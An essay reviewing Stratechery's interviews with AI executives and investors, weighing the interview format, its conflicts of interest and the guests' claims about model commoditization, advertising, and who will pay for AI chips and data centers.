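# The Stratechery Interviews with AI executives and investors

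## How the interviews work and why executives give them

Stratechery is a subscription newsletter about the business strategy of technology companies. Ben Thompson, an American analyst, started it in 2013 and has worked on it full time since 2014. He publishes interviews as well as essays, and since 2022 many of the interviews have been with people who build, sell or finance AI: Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Satya Nadella of Microsoft; Mark Zuckerberg of Meta; Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips; and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Thompson has interviewed nearly all of them more than once, so a reader can compare what they expected at one date with what they said a year or two later.

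Thompson came to this work from inside the industry, after an internship at Apple and jobs at Microsoft and at Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com (*About*). He publishes one free article a week and three updates for subscribers, who pay $15 a month or $150 a year for a bundle of the updates, the interviews and several podcasts. He had also planned on sponsors. Thompson (2026) recalls in *Presented by Stripe* that he had some for a month or two at the start, then decided that selling ads for a one-person business with a small audience was a waste of time. The newsletter ran without sponsors for the next twelve years.

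### The vocabulary of the questions

Three business terms recur in Thompson's questions. An Aggregator (he capitalizes it) is a company that gains power over its suppliers by owning the relationship with a very large number of users. Thompson summarized the idea in April 2026 in *AI*, Stratechery's running list of posts on the subject, writing that whoever controls demand has power over supply. A platform is a product that other companies build their own products and businesses on, as software makers did with Microsoft Windows. One company can be both an Aggregator and a platform, and Thompson wrote in November 2026 that the games company Roblox had a chance to be both. Commoditization is the process of rival products becoming interchangeable, so their makers compete mainly on price. Thompson wrote in May 2026 that Nvidia was fighting commoditization in its sales to the largest cloud companies.

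Thompson uses these terms in his questions. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, from October 2025, he proposed a platform theory, that OpenAI was trying to become "the Windows of AI". Later he asked an Aggregator question, whether OpenAI's hold on users was strong enough to make Zillow, the property-listings company, put its app inside ChatGPT whether it liked the idea or not. He asked about commoditization as early as December 2022, in an exchange reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Ben Thompson interview with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman* (2022), where he wondered whether value would move to the brand around text and images if they became commodities.

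### Format and access

Thompson starts interviews with first-time guests by asking about their background, which he uses to get at their motives. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman talked about his North Dakota childhood, a paid acting job as a gingerbread man and an unfinished chemistry textbook before the conversation reached OpenAI. Altman had missed the question in February 2023, when he shared an interview with Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, and joined from a car. Thompson asked him two years later, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. After hearing about Altman's early career, Thompson said he saw an ambitious young man positioning himself to build a transformative technology, and asked for the personal reason behind OpenAI, as distinct from the official ones.

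Thompson publishes each conversation as a podcast and a transcript, with a note that he has edited it lightly for clarity. The questions, interruptions and deflections stay in. This makes the transcript more useful than a quoted sentence in a news story for anyone checking a claim later, because they can read Thompson's challenge alongside the answer.

Interviews are normally for paying subscribers, but Thompson makes those with the chief executives of public companies free to read. OpenAI was private, and Thompson said his March 2025 interview with Altman technically belonged to his series with startup founders, whose companies do not publish business data. He made it free anyway, writing that OpenAI was a defining company of the era and that Altman, who was of much more interest than Thompson himself, should not be the reason to subscribe. He applied the same rule in October 2025.

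### Who has appeared

Huang was talking to Thompson about machine learning before the AI boom: Thompson (2022), in *Q&A with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang on integrating hardware and software*, published that conversation in March 2022, around Nvidia's GTC conference. The regular AI series began in October with Friedman and Gross. Thompson (2024), in *An Interview with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman About Apple and AI*, explains that he does not generally interview investors. He made an exception because the three of them thought there was too little activity or discussion around AI, and ChatGPT came out a month later. The main AI interviews with the people named above are these:

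| Date | Guest | Subject or occasion |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Huang | Nvidia's GTC conference |
| October 2022 | Friedman and Gross | The spread of AI, a month before ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | Friedman and Gross | ChatGPT and the near future |
| February 2023 | Altman, with Kevin Scott | Microsoft's new Bing search engine |
| Early 2023 | Huang | ChatGPT's impact; Nvidia's cloud service |
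| March, August and December 2023; February and June 2024 | Friedman and Gross | The series continues |
| 2024 | Nadella; Kevin Scott | Microsoft's approach to building AI |
| March 2025 | Altman | OpenAI as a consumer company |
| Spring 2025 | Zuckerberg | LlamaCon, Meta's AI developer conference |
| 2025 | Huang | US chip rules, China, the Middle East |
| October 2025 | Altman | OpenAI's DevDay conference; data-center deals |
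| March 17, 2026 | Huang | GTC 2026 keynote |
| April 28, 2026 | Altman, with Matt Garman of Amazon Web Services | Bedrock Managed Agents, an Amazon product |
| June 4, 2026 | Nadella | Microsoft's role in AI; the OpenAI relationship |
| September 4, 2026 | Brockman | OpenAI's Astra model |

Zuckerberg had also spoken to Thompson in October 2021 and October 2022.

Anthropic makes the Claude models and is OpenAI's closest rival, but neither Thompson's list of AI posts nor Stratechery's *Anthropic* page, which collects posts about the company, includes an interview with an Anthropic leader from May to early December 2026. Thompson did write about the company in that period. In June he argued that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively, and in the fall he called chief executive Dario Amodei's proposal to pace frontier development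 unrealistic. The only fall interview listed on the page is with Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the software company Palantir, about what the headline calls "the AI Religious War". It is unclear whether Anthropic turned Thompson down or he never asked. During those months, readers of the series got OpenAI's view of alignment from its president but Anthropic's view only second-hand.

### Zuckerberg, twice in one week

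Thompson's interviews focus on strategy. He asks who a company's customers and suppliers are, what it gives up by choosing one course over another, and how it expects to earn back the money it spends. He mostly doesn't ask how good the technology is or how anyone would know.

Two interviews that Zuckerberg gave in the same week in the spring of 2025 show the difference. One was with Thompson and the other was with Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who questions AI researchers and executives at length. Thompson heard about Patel's interview just before recording his own. In the introduction to *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, he sent readers to Patel for the specifics of Llama, Meta's family of openly released models.

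In *Mark Zuckerberg*, Patel asked about model quality almost at once. He said that Llama 4 Maverick was 35th on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and that models in its class from OpenAI and Google seemed to be beating it on major benchmarks, and he asked what Zuckerberg made of that. When Zuckerberg answered that Meta's real benchmark was the value people got from its own assistant, Patel objected that nobody could compare other companies' models that way. He then asked why Zuckerberg would bother building personal assistants first if he believed in an intelligence explosion, the idea that AI able to do AI research would improve itself within weeks or months.

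Thompson opened by listing the developer products that Facebook had announced at its conferences since 2007. He pointed out that most were dead or much reduced, and asked whether that was a disappointment or a lesson. Most of his next questions were about a new service that let outside developers pay to use Llama on Meta's computers. He asked why anyone would go to another cloud provider if Meta charged almost no markup, and whether Meta would turn away a customer that grew too big. Zuckerberg said they had not thought much about the second question. Thompson also asked whether other companies that benefit from Llama should help pay to train it, and what Meta gained economically by giving the model away.

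Each interviewer got something the other did not, though Patel covered a wider range because he also asked about business models. An interviewer focused on strategy can let some claims pass. When Zuckerberg told Thompson that many people had first tested Llama 4 through outside hosting companies whose versions had bugs, Thompson asked how quickly Meta had decided to offer its own service. He did not ask whether the model itself was weaker than its rivals, which was the first thing Patel wanted to know. Someone who read only the Stratechery transcript would understand Meta's incentives well but get an overly favorable impression of its model.

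### What the guest gains, and what limits the interviewer

The audience is an obvious attraction. Thompson says it includes technology executives, venture capitalists and other investors in more than 85 countries, so a chief executive can reach customers, shareholders and competitors in one interview, and everyone else can read the transcript for free. What praise there is comes partly from the same circle. After Stratechery published *An Interview with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman about ChatGPT* (2022), Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, called it an "Excellent listen" in a post. The economics blog Marginal Revolution excerpted the conversation. Sustained outside criticism of the interviews as journalism is hard to find, but this is weak evidence of quality because few people review interviews in trade newsletters.

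Guests also get an interviewer who has already thought hard about their company and often agrees with them. Thompson told Zuckerberg that he had defended Meta's earlier decision not to sell access to its models, and said of its plan to automate advertising, "You're preaching to the choir". This sympathy can draw out admissions that a hostile interviewer might not get. In March 2025 Thompson asked Altman whether OpenAI's nonprofit structure had become "a millstone around the company's neck", and Altman said that with hindsight they would of course have set the company up differently.

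The timing of the interviews mostly follows the companies' schedules. At least eight of the twelve executive interviews in the table fall on or near a product announcement or a company conference. Stratechery's *Interviews* page links the first Altman interview to the new Bing, and the *Daily Update* links Huang's March 2026 interview to the GTC keynote. Zuckerberg's interview came the day before the LlamaCon keynote and two days before Meta reported earnings. Meta had already briefed Thompson on some of the announcements and given him the new Meta AI app. Thompson recorded the Brockman interview before OpenAI announced Astra and published it the day after the announcement. An early briefing lets the interviewer ask better-informed questions about the plan, but it is then too early to ask about problems that emerge once outsiders use the product.

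Executives give fewer interviews when they or their companies are in trouble. When a scandal put Huang's future at Nvidia in doubt in November 2026, Thompson covered it in several posts, but his list for those weeks has no interview with Huang. Brockman's interview is a partial exception, since Thompson used the occasion of a launch to argue with him about a security incident.

Time is also limited. Thompson had about 40 minutes with Altman in October 2025. The *Financial Times* had by then put the value of OpenAI's recent infrastructure deals at around a trillion dollars. Thompson covered chips, debt, hardware, apps, shopping and video, and rarely asked more than a couple of follow-ups on any of them. When he asked about memory chips, Altman replied that it would all make sense in a few months, and the conversation moved on.

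Thompson then spoke more candidly about the series' own weakness than he does anywhere else in it. He said that OpenAI's strategy already made sense to him, "which kind of scares me about this interview". When Altman asked why, Thompson answered that "there's maybe a confirmation bias risk". He had published a theory of OpenAI that same day, and the company's chief executive seemed to be confirming it. He also withdrew an old criticism, that OpenAI should not spend scarce computing power on selling its models to developers. He may have been right to, but his only new evidence was Altman's account of the plan, and Altman had an interest in making it sound coherent.

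### The ethics policy and the Stripe sponsorship

Thompson has fairly strict rules against the cruder kinds of influence. He takes no money from any company for an opinion, holds no individual stocks in companies he writes about (his retirement accounts hold broad funds that he does not control), and pays his own way to company events. Since 2016 he has refused consulting and speaking work from companies he covers. That last rule costs him money, since he charges everyone else $400,000 to $1 million to speak. Patel's Zuckerberg episode, by comparison, carried advertising from Scale and Lambda, which sell training data and computing power to AI developers.

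On October 21, 2026, the payments company Stripe became Stratechery's exclusive sponsor, with its name on the interview podcast's cover art and occasional ads inside the interviews. Thompson says that the contract gives him "total editorial independence" and that Stripe cannot tell him what to write or leave out. In his revised policy, he still calls the conflict of interest inescapable, makes no claim of objectivity about Stripe, and promises to disclose the relationship in every post where it may be relevant. He says he was never truly objective about the company, because his subscriptions depend on its billing software and its founders, Patrick and John Collison, are his friends.

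Every interview in the table predates the sponsorship, so the advertising money cannot explain how Thompson handled any of them. But the older ties to Stripe already existed, and Stripe has closer connections to AI than its payments business might suggest. Brockman was Stripe's technology chief before he co-founded OpenAI, and he discussed those years with Thompson less than seven weeks before the sponsorship was announced. In August 2026 Thompson had covered a report that Stripe was buying OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' AI models. He interpreted the deal as a bet on a future market of models and a chance at Aggregation. If the purchase goes through, his sponsor will have a direct stake in whether models become interchangeable, one of the questions he asks guests most often.

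## Will the profits go to models or to products?

Thompson raised this question most directly on March 20, 2025, when he asked Altman which would be worth more in five years, a site with a billion daily users that did not have to work to attract them, or the state-of-the-art model. Altman answered, "The 1-billion user site I think." OpenAI had started as a research lab with no plan for a product, and Altman also said he had never expected to run a big consumer internet company.

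He explained it by comparing AGI to the transistor. He expected it to be cheap and to spread into everything, but not to set one company apart from another on its own. He saw value in three places. The first was a giant internet company with three or four services on the scale of ChatGPT, sold as a single subscription. It would also have new devices and browsers, and a personal AI that people could use to sign in to other sites. The second was inference, where the company that supplied the most at the lowest cost would win. The third was research that produced the very best models. He thought most models behind "the very, very leading edge" would commoditize quickly.

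The audience is worth more than the model only if all but the best models become interchangeable, users stay with a service that has information about them, and somebody pays enough to cover the cost of serving them. Altman ranked the audience above the best models, but he still counted those models as valuable.

### Are models becoming interchangeable?

In early 2025, it looked as though the profits would go to products rather than models. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had just offered a frontier model for free, and Thompson mentioned that LG had released a model that day. A few weeks later, Zuckerberg told Stratechery that Meta had talked to other companies about sharing the cost of training Llama, but some that he had expected to join had started their own models instead.

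OpenAI has roughly followed Altman's theory, which implies giving away what others already give away and charging for the rest. When Thompson asked whether OpenAI should respond to DeepSeek by making its own models freely available, Altman said, "I think we should do that." In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download and run, but it kept its strongest models closed.

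In April 2026 Altman told Stratechery that he was somewhat surprised by how much of the demand was "at the absolute frontier". He said far more customers were asking for extra capacity at any price than were arguing about the price. If most of the money goes to the best models, it matters less that the others are interchangeable.

Profit margins pointed the same way. In *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, from late 2025, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Nadella together with Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Dylan Patel said that Anthropic's gross margin on inference (the share of revenue left after the cost of running the models) had risen from well below 40% to above 60% within the year. Over the same period, competition had increased and more free Chinese models had appeared. Commoditization ought to push margins down. One company's margin over one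 year is weak evidence about 2030, but it does count against the idea that commoditization happens quickly.

### Platform or Aggregator?

Altman bases his case for customer loyalty on memory. In October 2025 he told Stratechery that most people would want one AI service across their whole life, and would want it to remember them when they used it inside another company's product. A rival would presumably have to learn about them from scratch. But when Thompson asked whether the consumer market would be winner-take-all, Altman said he would bet against it.

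Thompson had objected in March that it is hard to be both a platform and an Aggregator. He gave the example of Facebook, which benefited when the shift to mobile phones forced it to give up its platform ambitions and become a network of content and ads. He asked whether supporting outside developers would distract OpenAI from an opportunity as large as Facebook's. Altman replied that OpenAI would be a platform only in the way Google is, where people sign in to other sites with their Google account and take their information with them.

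Zuckerberg agreed with about half of this. He said games and apps had made up about 20% of Facebook's business when it went public in 2012, before Apple's rules for phone apps left that line with little future. He thought Facebook might have become what it became "and also done more". But he now saw a tension between being mainly a consumer company and being mainly a developer company, and said he was less focused on the developer side.

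OpenAI tried for both with apps in ChatGPT, which it launched that October. Altman said that its earlier plugins "didn't work", and that GPTs, which are custom versions of ChatGPT, were used mainly inside companies or in one person's own workflow. When Thompson asked about forcing Zillow into ChatGPT, Altman said no. He said OpenAI could have pulled in the listings and displayed them its own way, which might have been slightly better for users but bad for Zillow. He had insisted instead on a design in which the partner's app takes over the screen and the user links an account with the partner.

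Altman took the same position on Instant Checkout, a feature for buying things inside ChatGPT, where the merchant keeps the direct relationship with the customer. Thompson pointed out that some social networks had dropped in-app checkout because fewer shoppers bought that way. Altman thought the feature was better for everyone, but conceded that OpenAI might "learn some lesson that everybody else learned".

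To win partners over, Altman gave up some of an Aggregator's power in both cases. A year later OpenAI needed their help less. Brockman told Stratechery in September 2026 that for two years AI had been able to use most software only through specially written connectors. Astra could operate programs through the screen as a person does, which he described as "almost this universal connector". That weakens the bargaining position of partners like Zillow, but it doesn't help OpenAI keep users, because any rival model with the same skill can operate the same software. None of these interviews gives figures for how many people leave ChatGPT for a competitor, and of Altman's three conditions, loyalty has the least evidence for or against it.

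### Altman comes round to advertising

Thompson believed that serving billions of people meant selling ads. In March 2025 he argued that subscriptions suit people who actively look for better tools, but most people don't, and they won't pay for productivity software even when it would be worth the money. Advertising lets a company reach everyone else and earn more from each user without raising prices, since advertisers pay. ChatGPT had the further advantages that its users typed in what they wanted at length and that OpenAI had no older business to damage. Thompson called the case "super obvious" and told Altman he was already late.

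Altman said he was not opposed to advertising in principle, but he was more excited about charging a lot for an automated software engineer than about making "some number of dimes" from ads. When Thompson said that most people don't pay for such things, he answered, "Let's find out." He liked the idea of OpenAI taking a commission of perhaps 2% when someone bought a product they found through Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long web searches, provided the company never took money to change its recommendations. He said of ordinary advertising, "I kind of just don't like ads that much."

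Thompson suggested that DeepSeek had amazed people partly because they had never seen OpenAI's reasoning models, which were available only to paying users. "Totally," said Altman, who added that DeepSeek had changed his mind about what to offer free and that free users would get GPT-5. This was a sensible response to a competitor, but giving a better model to people who pay nothing increases OpenAI's need for another source of income.

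By October he had come to like Instagram's ads. He said they had shown him things he would never have found otherwise, and he had bought a bunch of them. They made him think that "maybe ads don't always suck", although he had viewed the rest of internet advertising as a sort of tax. He expected that OpenAI could find a good ad product but did not yet know what it was. He worried that people's trust in ChatGPT would fall sharply if it ever gave anything other than its best answer.

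In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT in the United States for people using the free version or the cheapest subscription, and the test began in February. Thompson had been right about the direction. The ads don't weaken Altman's claim about the billion users, and probably strengthen it, since the claim requires only that somebody pay for them. It is less clear whether ads can cover the cost, because each ChatGPT answer uses much more computing power than showing someone a friend's photo.

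Sora, the AI video app that OpenAI launched in the fall of 2025, was an extreme case. Altman was delighted that more than 30% of its active users in the first few days were making videos, compared with about 1% under the old rule of thumb for online communities. But a lot of them were making funny clips to send to three friends, and he said no ad model could support the cost of that, so people would have to pay for some of their videos.

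### Nadella and Zuckerberg back their own businesses

Nadella wants models to be interchangeable, and Microsoft would gain if they were. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Satya Nadella About Aligning Microsoft and AI*, from May 2024, he compared the partnership with OpenAI to Microsoft's old one with Intel, which made the processors for Windows PCs. Microsoft supplied the infrastructure, OpenAI supplied the models, and both built applications, as did everyone else. He preferred this specialization to owning every layer, because he thought owning every layer "works beautifully" only until one layer falls behind. He also expected very few markets to have a single winner.

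Thompson asked why competition among the cloud companies would change if models were going to be commodities. Nadella replied that the largest cloud companies had a structural advantage because the world would need far more computing. He also said that OpenAI's models had brought Azure, Microsoft's cloud, new customers such as Shopify and Spotify. This example weakens the case that models are interchangeable, because Azure attracted those companies with models that Amazon and Google could not sell.

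Nadella's argument was sharper by the time he spoke to Patel. He said a company that makes models might suffer a "winner's curse", doing the hard, inventive work only to be "one copy away" from seeing the result commoditized. Whoever holds the customer's data and the software around the model can take a free model and train it further. Nadella granted that one could also argue the opposite. When Dylan Patel raised Anthropic's rising margins, Nadella answered that if one supplier priced its model too high, a software maker would switch to another, so long as there was competition.

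Microsoft's experience with coding tools is the best evidence against Nadella. Microsoft had the customers through GitHub, which it owned and where much of the world's software is stored, and its GitHub Copilot was first to market, but it lost ground to a better model. Dylan Patel estimated that Copilot's share of revenue from AI coding tools had fallen within a year from well above half to under a quarter. Nadella argued that a smaller share of a much larger market can still be a better business, and that the market had grown about tenfold. But he did not dispute the cause of the decline when Thompson raised it in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, from June 2026. "Anthropic showed up with a model," he said, and with a different approach, in which an agent works through a whole task instead of completing lines of code.

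In June 2026 Nadella described Microsoft's role as the "trusted purveyor of a platform". The company had just announced seven models of its own, which customers can train on their private data. He wanted every company to write its own tests, run different models on them, and switch when another model did better. For Land O'Lakes, the dairy company, a model with 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had matched the result of one with 500 billion. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, so it could use that technology alongside its own models. Thompson suggested that the partnership had made Microsoft complacent. Nadella instead compared 2026 with 2018, when Microsoft was not in this competition at all.

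Thompson also doubted that swapping models was as easy as Nadella made it sound. His example was Copilot Cowork, an office agent that Microsoft had developed with Anthropic. Nadella said that Cowork's models were fully interchangeable and that his own copy already ran mostly on OpenAI's. Thompson conceded the point at the time, but then told readers he could find no documentation of Cowork working with anything but Anthropic's models.

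The most novel part of the conversation was about Project Solara, a platform Microsoft has previewed for devices that connect people to agents running in the cloud. A hospital or hotel would supply its own agent and buy cheap hardware for it. Nadella said he was not building a Copilot device, and that it was right for Microsoft to start with businesses. He expects many companies to own agents and Microsoft to supply the platform they all run on, as it did with Windows.

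Zuckerberg's plan needs no one outside Meta to pay for a model at all. In the spring of 2025 he listed four ways that AI would earn money for the company:

- **Advertising.** A business would state its goal and what it would pay, connect a bank account, and let Meta make the ads, find the customers and measure the results.
- **Feeds.** Better recommendations, and a flood of material made by AI, would keep people in the apps for longer.
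- **Business messaging.** Shops would have an AI to handle sales and customer support in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, and would pay Meta once it brought in extra sales.
- **The Meta AI assistant.** It would eventually recommend products and sell subscriptions.

Of the four items, he had the most interesting evidence for messaging. As he remembered it, Thailand and Vietnam were Meta's sixth and seventh largest countries by revenue, though their economies ranked in the thirties. Labor there is cheap enough for businesses to pay people to chat with customers, and he expected AI to make this affordable everywhere. He said Meta could do well if two or three of the four worked.

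This also explains why Zuckerberg could give Llama away. Meta had always earned more by using an additional chip to improve feeds or ads than it could by using it to serve outside developers. He told Thompson that Meta trained its own models because it needed them for its products, and only later decided to release them. Thompson asked why a company with so many users also needed a separate chatbot. Zuckerberg said that some people wanted one, and that about a billion people a month were already using Meta AI, most of them inside WhatsApp. He thought most people who already had ChatGPT would not switch to a copy of it, but might use an assistant built into the app they text with.

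All three chief executives expected the profits to go to the part of the industry where their own company was strongest. They may sincerely believe this, and may have built their companies around it. But each had something other than models to sell, so their agreement that models would become commodities is weaker evidence than it seems.

### OpenAI goes to Amazon for customers

OpenAI's billion users were of limited help in selling to large companies. Many of those companies already kept their data with Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, and wanted to use AI there, but Microsoft was the only cloud provider allowed to offer OpenAI's models. Thompson had been pointing out for some time that this gave Anthropic an advantage.

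Thompson interviewed Altman and Matt Garman, the head of AWS, together on a Friday in April 2026, when the exclusivity was still in force. He asked Altman whether the new product would cause trouble under the agreement. The following Monday, Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms, and Thompson published the interview the next day. OpenAI could now sell all its products on any cloud, although they would normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology became non-exclusive. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue, while OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, up to a cap. Thompson thought Microsoft agreed because the exclusivity was hurting the value of its large stake in OpenAI.

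The product, Bedrock Managed Agents, combines OpenAI's models with Amazon's systems for identity, permissions and record-keeping, and the customer's data stays within AWS. Thompson's "cynical view" was that Altman wanted access to Amazon's business customers, who wanted OpenAI's models. Altman said he was "clearly thrilled" to get that access, though he hoped people would remember the product for more than that.

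Altman also described a change in the technology that counts against Nadella's plan. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and permissions. Nadella wants to own the harness and swap the models, but Altman no longer thought the two were entirely separable. When Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did something amazing for him, he could not always tell whether the model or the harness was responsible, and he expected them to merge further. Thompson, who had argued that value collects wherever two parts of a product have to go together, remarked that this theory suited OpenAI, and Altman agreed that it was in his interest.

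### Brockman on the billion users

In September 2026 Thompson asked Brockman whether ChatGPT's success with consumers had been almost a negative, because it had distracted OpenAI, used up its chips and made it late to the business market. Brockman said that people inside OpenAI argued about this all the time and that there was "some truth" to the view that it had been late to agents. He also said that people who use ChatGPT in place of a search engine may not notice when the model gets smarter, so a better model does not automatically make them more valuable customers.

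Brockman nevertheless called the billion users an investment that would pay off as models improved. He said OpenAI no longer wanted separate consumer and business products and was building one system for both. It had rebuilt ChatGPT on Codex, so that people who came to ask questions could also have it book tickets or do office work. Thompson wondered whether this mostly suited OpenAI's internal organization and gave ordinary users a product they weren't prepared for. Brockman answered that the AI could show them what else it could do.

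OpenAI had canceled its Sora app because of the same need for focus. Brockman said that the technology was amazing, but that OpenAI was short of computing power and could not prioritize the entertainment side of the consumer market. Less than a year earlier, Altman had cited Sora as proof of how much people want to create things.

Thompson also asked whether OpenAI had to build products because companies like Microsoft were trying to commoditize its models. Brockman did not accept the framing and said OpenAI's aim was to get more people using AI. He gave the example of health, which about 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about. OpenAI was also building products for doctors and hospitals, and thought it could help match patients to clinical trials. This is a better argument for the billion users than any Altman offered in 2025, because a company that sold only a model would not have those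 patients to match.

Brockman's figures were for weekly use, whereas Thompson had asked in 2025 about a billion daily users. With three and a half years to go, OpenAI had nearly reached the audience Altman described but had still fallen behind with customers who would pay more for a better agent.

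## Who will pay for the computing power

Thompson held the first of his seven conversations with Friedman and Gross in October 2022, when they were launching a grant program to get more people building with AI. Three years later, he asked Altman who would pay for all the chips and data centers OpenAI had arranged to use.

### Friedman and Gross on chips, products and bubbles

Thompson called Friedman and Gross two of the leading investors in AI, and in June 2024 he warned readers that the two men might own stakes in the companies they discussed. They were well informed, but they also stood to gain if others got excited about AI.

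Stratechery's *Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross*, the page for the series, lists a "GPU paradox" among the subjects of the December 2022 conversation. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips Nvidia sells for AI.) In June 2024, Gross described intelligence as something companies bought from a well in Taiwan, where TSMC manufactures the most advanced chips. He thought only Apple could book more of TSMC's capacity than Nvidia, and he believed Nvidia had bought capacity in advance in 2022 to defend itself.

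Friedman thought there were many good models but few good products. He said three to five companies had reached about the same level, and he expected prices to keep falling by 90% a year, leaving none of them with pricing power. People were still learning how to make the models useful, and he said, "It's really shocking to me how little has happened." Thompson noted that they had begun the series by complaining that nobody was building products, which was still almost true. Friedman seems to have been wrong about pricing power at the frontier, since by April 2026 Altman had customers asking for more capacity at any price.

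Discussing whether AI was a bubble, Gross said he did not understand why a small model running on a phone or laptop couldn't do most everyday work, and he admitted that this conflicted with building so many data centers. He responded to this doubt by comparing AI to the telecom bubble. People looking back at it easily remember Pets.com, he said, but at the time it was very hard to imagine social networking. He guessed that AI's equivalent of social networking might be new science, such as drugs and new kinds of energy, which would need the largest models. He may be right, but an investor could make the same argument during any bubble, because it relies on future customers whom nobody can yet identify.

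Six days after Stratechery published that conversation, Gross and two co-founders announced Safe Superintelligence, a new AI laboratory. By the summer of 2025, he and Friedman had both joined Meta, one of the largest buyers of the chips they had discussed.

### Huang before and after ChatGPT

Huang spent much of his first interview explaining what Nvidia's chips were for. An ordinary processor, or CPU, works through a program largely one step at a time, while a GPU does thousands of simple calculations at once. In accelerated computing, the GPU handles the parts of a job that suit it. Nvidia first built GPUs to draw video games, then made them programmable, and then released CUDA, free software that lets programmers use Nvidia's chips for other work. Machine learning turned out to need many simple calculations at once too.

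Nvidia paid to make its chips programmable long before customers wanted it. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about Manufacturing Intelligence*, from March 2022, Huang said that programmability, which existing games could not use, raised costs and squeezed the company's profit margins. Thompson asked what he told people who thought AI was always ten years away and Nvidia was just making money on cryptocurrency. Huang answered that AI was already at work in software that predicts what each person wants to see on a phone.

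Six months later Nvidia had too many chips. Gamers were buying less than they had during the pandemic, and cryptocurrency miners were selling off their used GPUs. In Stratechery's *An Interview With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Building the Omniverse Cloud*, Huang spoke of "two fairly horrific quarters". He said the time between ordering chips and receiving them had grown from about four months to a year and a half, so Nvidia had committed to supplies for a market that then shrank. He was glad that the prepaid capacity would go to new products, including Hopper, Nvidia's next data-center chip.

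ChatGPT appeared two months later. Huang called it AI's "iPhone moment" because he thought it had created a new kind of computer that anyone could program in ordinary language. Executives who had politely watched his keynotes called to say they now understood. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About AI’s iPhone Moment* (March 2023), he described a sudden increase in demand for training larger models and for inference, as companies put AI into products like Microsoft Office.

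Thompson then raised what may have been the same GPU paradox, asking Huang why Nvidia had just written off orders at TSMC for chips that hadn't been made yet when AI was growing so fast. Huang said that Nvidia had expected 2022 to be much bigger, and that customers now wanted Hopper rather than older chips. His answer was reasonable, but it means that the company with perhaps the best view of demand for AI chips had badly misjudged it within months of ChatGPT's release. Suppliers' forecasts of how much the world will need in 2028 may also be wrong.

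### What an "AI factory" costs

Huang used the phrase "AI factories" in his March 2022 keynote. By the time of Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025), he meant it almost literally. A data center takes in electricity and produces tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model generates, which its owner sells. Its power supply is fixed, so its income depends on how many tokens it can make per watt and how much people will pay for them.

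Huang also gave the series' fullest answer about who will finally pay. He said companies spend about a trillion dollars a year on information technology, but AI would also draw on the money they spend on workers and factories, which he guessed at $50 trillion. He said he would hire an AI agent for $100,000 a year "in a heartbeat" if it made a $500,000 employee more productive. So employers would pay, out of budgets that now go largely to labor. The $50 trillion is total spending, though, and Huang did not estimate how much of it would go to AI.

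Huang argued that Nvidia's chips were worth their price because, against a much less efficient rival, "even free is not cheap enough." He supposed that a one-gigawatt data center cost $30 billion for land, buildings, power and operation, plus $50 billion for Nvidia's computers. A buyer whose chips did half as much work per watt would need two such sites to do the same work, at $60 billion before buying any computers. To match Nvidia's total of $80 billion, the rival's computers would have to cost a fifth as much per gigawatt. If the rival's chips did only a third as much work per watt, the sites alone would cost $90 billion, more than the Nvidia data center with its computers included.

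A year later, Huang's own figures were less favorable to this argument. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), he put the cost of a one-gigawatt site at $50 billion to $60 billion, of which land, power and buildings took only $15 billion to $17 billion. At the middle of those ranges, land, power and buildings for three sites would cost about $48 billion, less than the $55 billion for one complete site, so free chips a third as efficient would be worth having. This assumes that a buyer can get the extra power. The more efficient chip is worth more where power is scarce and less where it is plentiful, as Thompson pointed out about China and the Gulf states.

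### Different chips for different jobs

A model answers a question in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the question along with the earlier conversation and any documents, which takes a lot of calculation. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer token by token, and memory speed matters more. In 2025 Nvidia introduced Dynamo, software that divides these stages among the GPUs in a data center. Huang called it the operating system of an AI factory.

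In 2026 Huang added a different kind of chip. Nvidia had hired the team and licensed the technology of Groq, a startup whose chips produce tokens very fast but serve fewer users at once. Nvidia planned to use Groq's chips for part of the decode stage and leave the heavier calculation to its GPUs. Thompson objected that a year earlier Huang had shown a chart in which Nvidia's GPUs covered every combination of speed and volume, and told him, "But now you're here saying, 'Well, it doesn't quite cover the whole thing'."

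Huang replied that GPUs still covered it better than anything else, and that coding agents had created customers who would pay for extra speed. He said he would pay for a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that made his engineers' work ten times faster. But he advised companies against adding Groq's chips if two-thirds of their users paid nothing, because the chips would take power away from serving those users. His advice implies that a company with a billion mostly free users gets less from Nvidia's most expensive equipment than a company with fewer users who pay well.

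OpenAI designed its own chip, called Jalapeño. In September 2026, Thompson suggested to Brockman that OpenAI was trying to commoditize its suppliers, and asked whether the chip did more than save money. Brockman said OpenAI had been advising chip companies since 2017 and some of them didn't listen. With its own team, he said, OpenAI could build chips for the models it expected to have.

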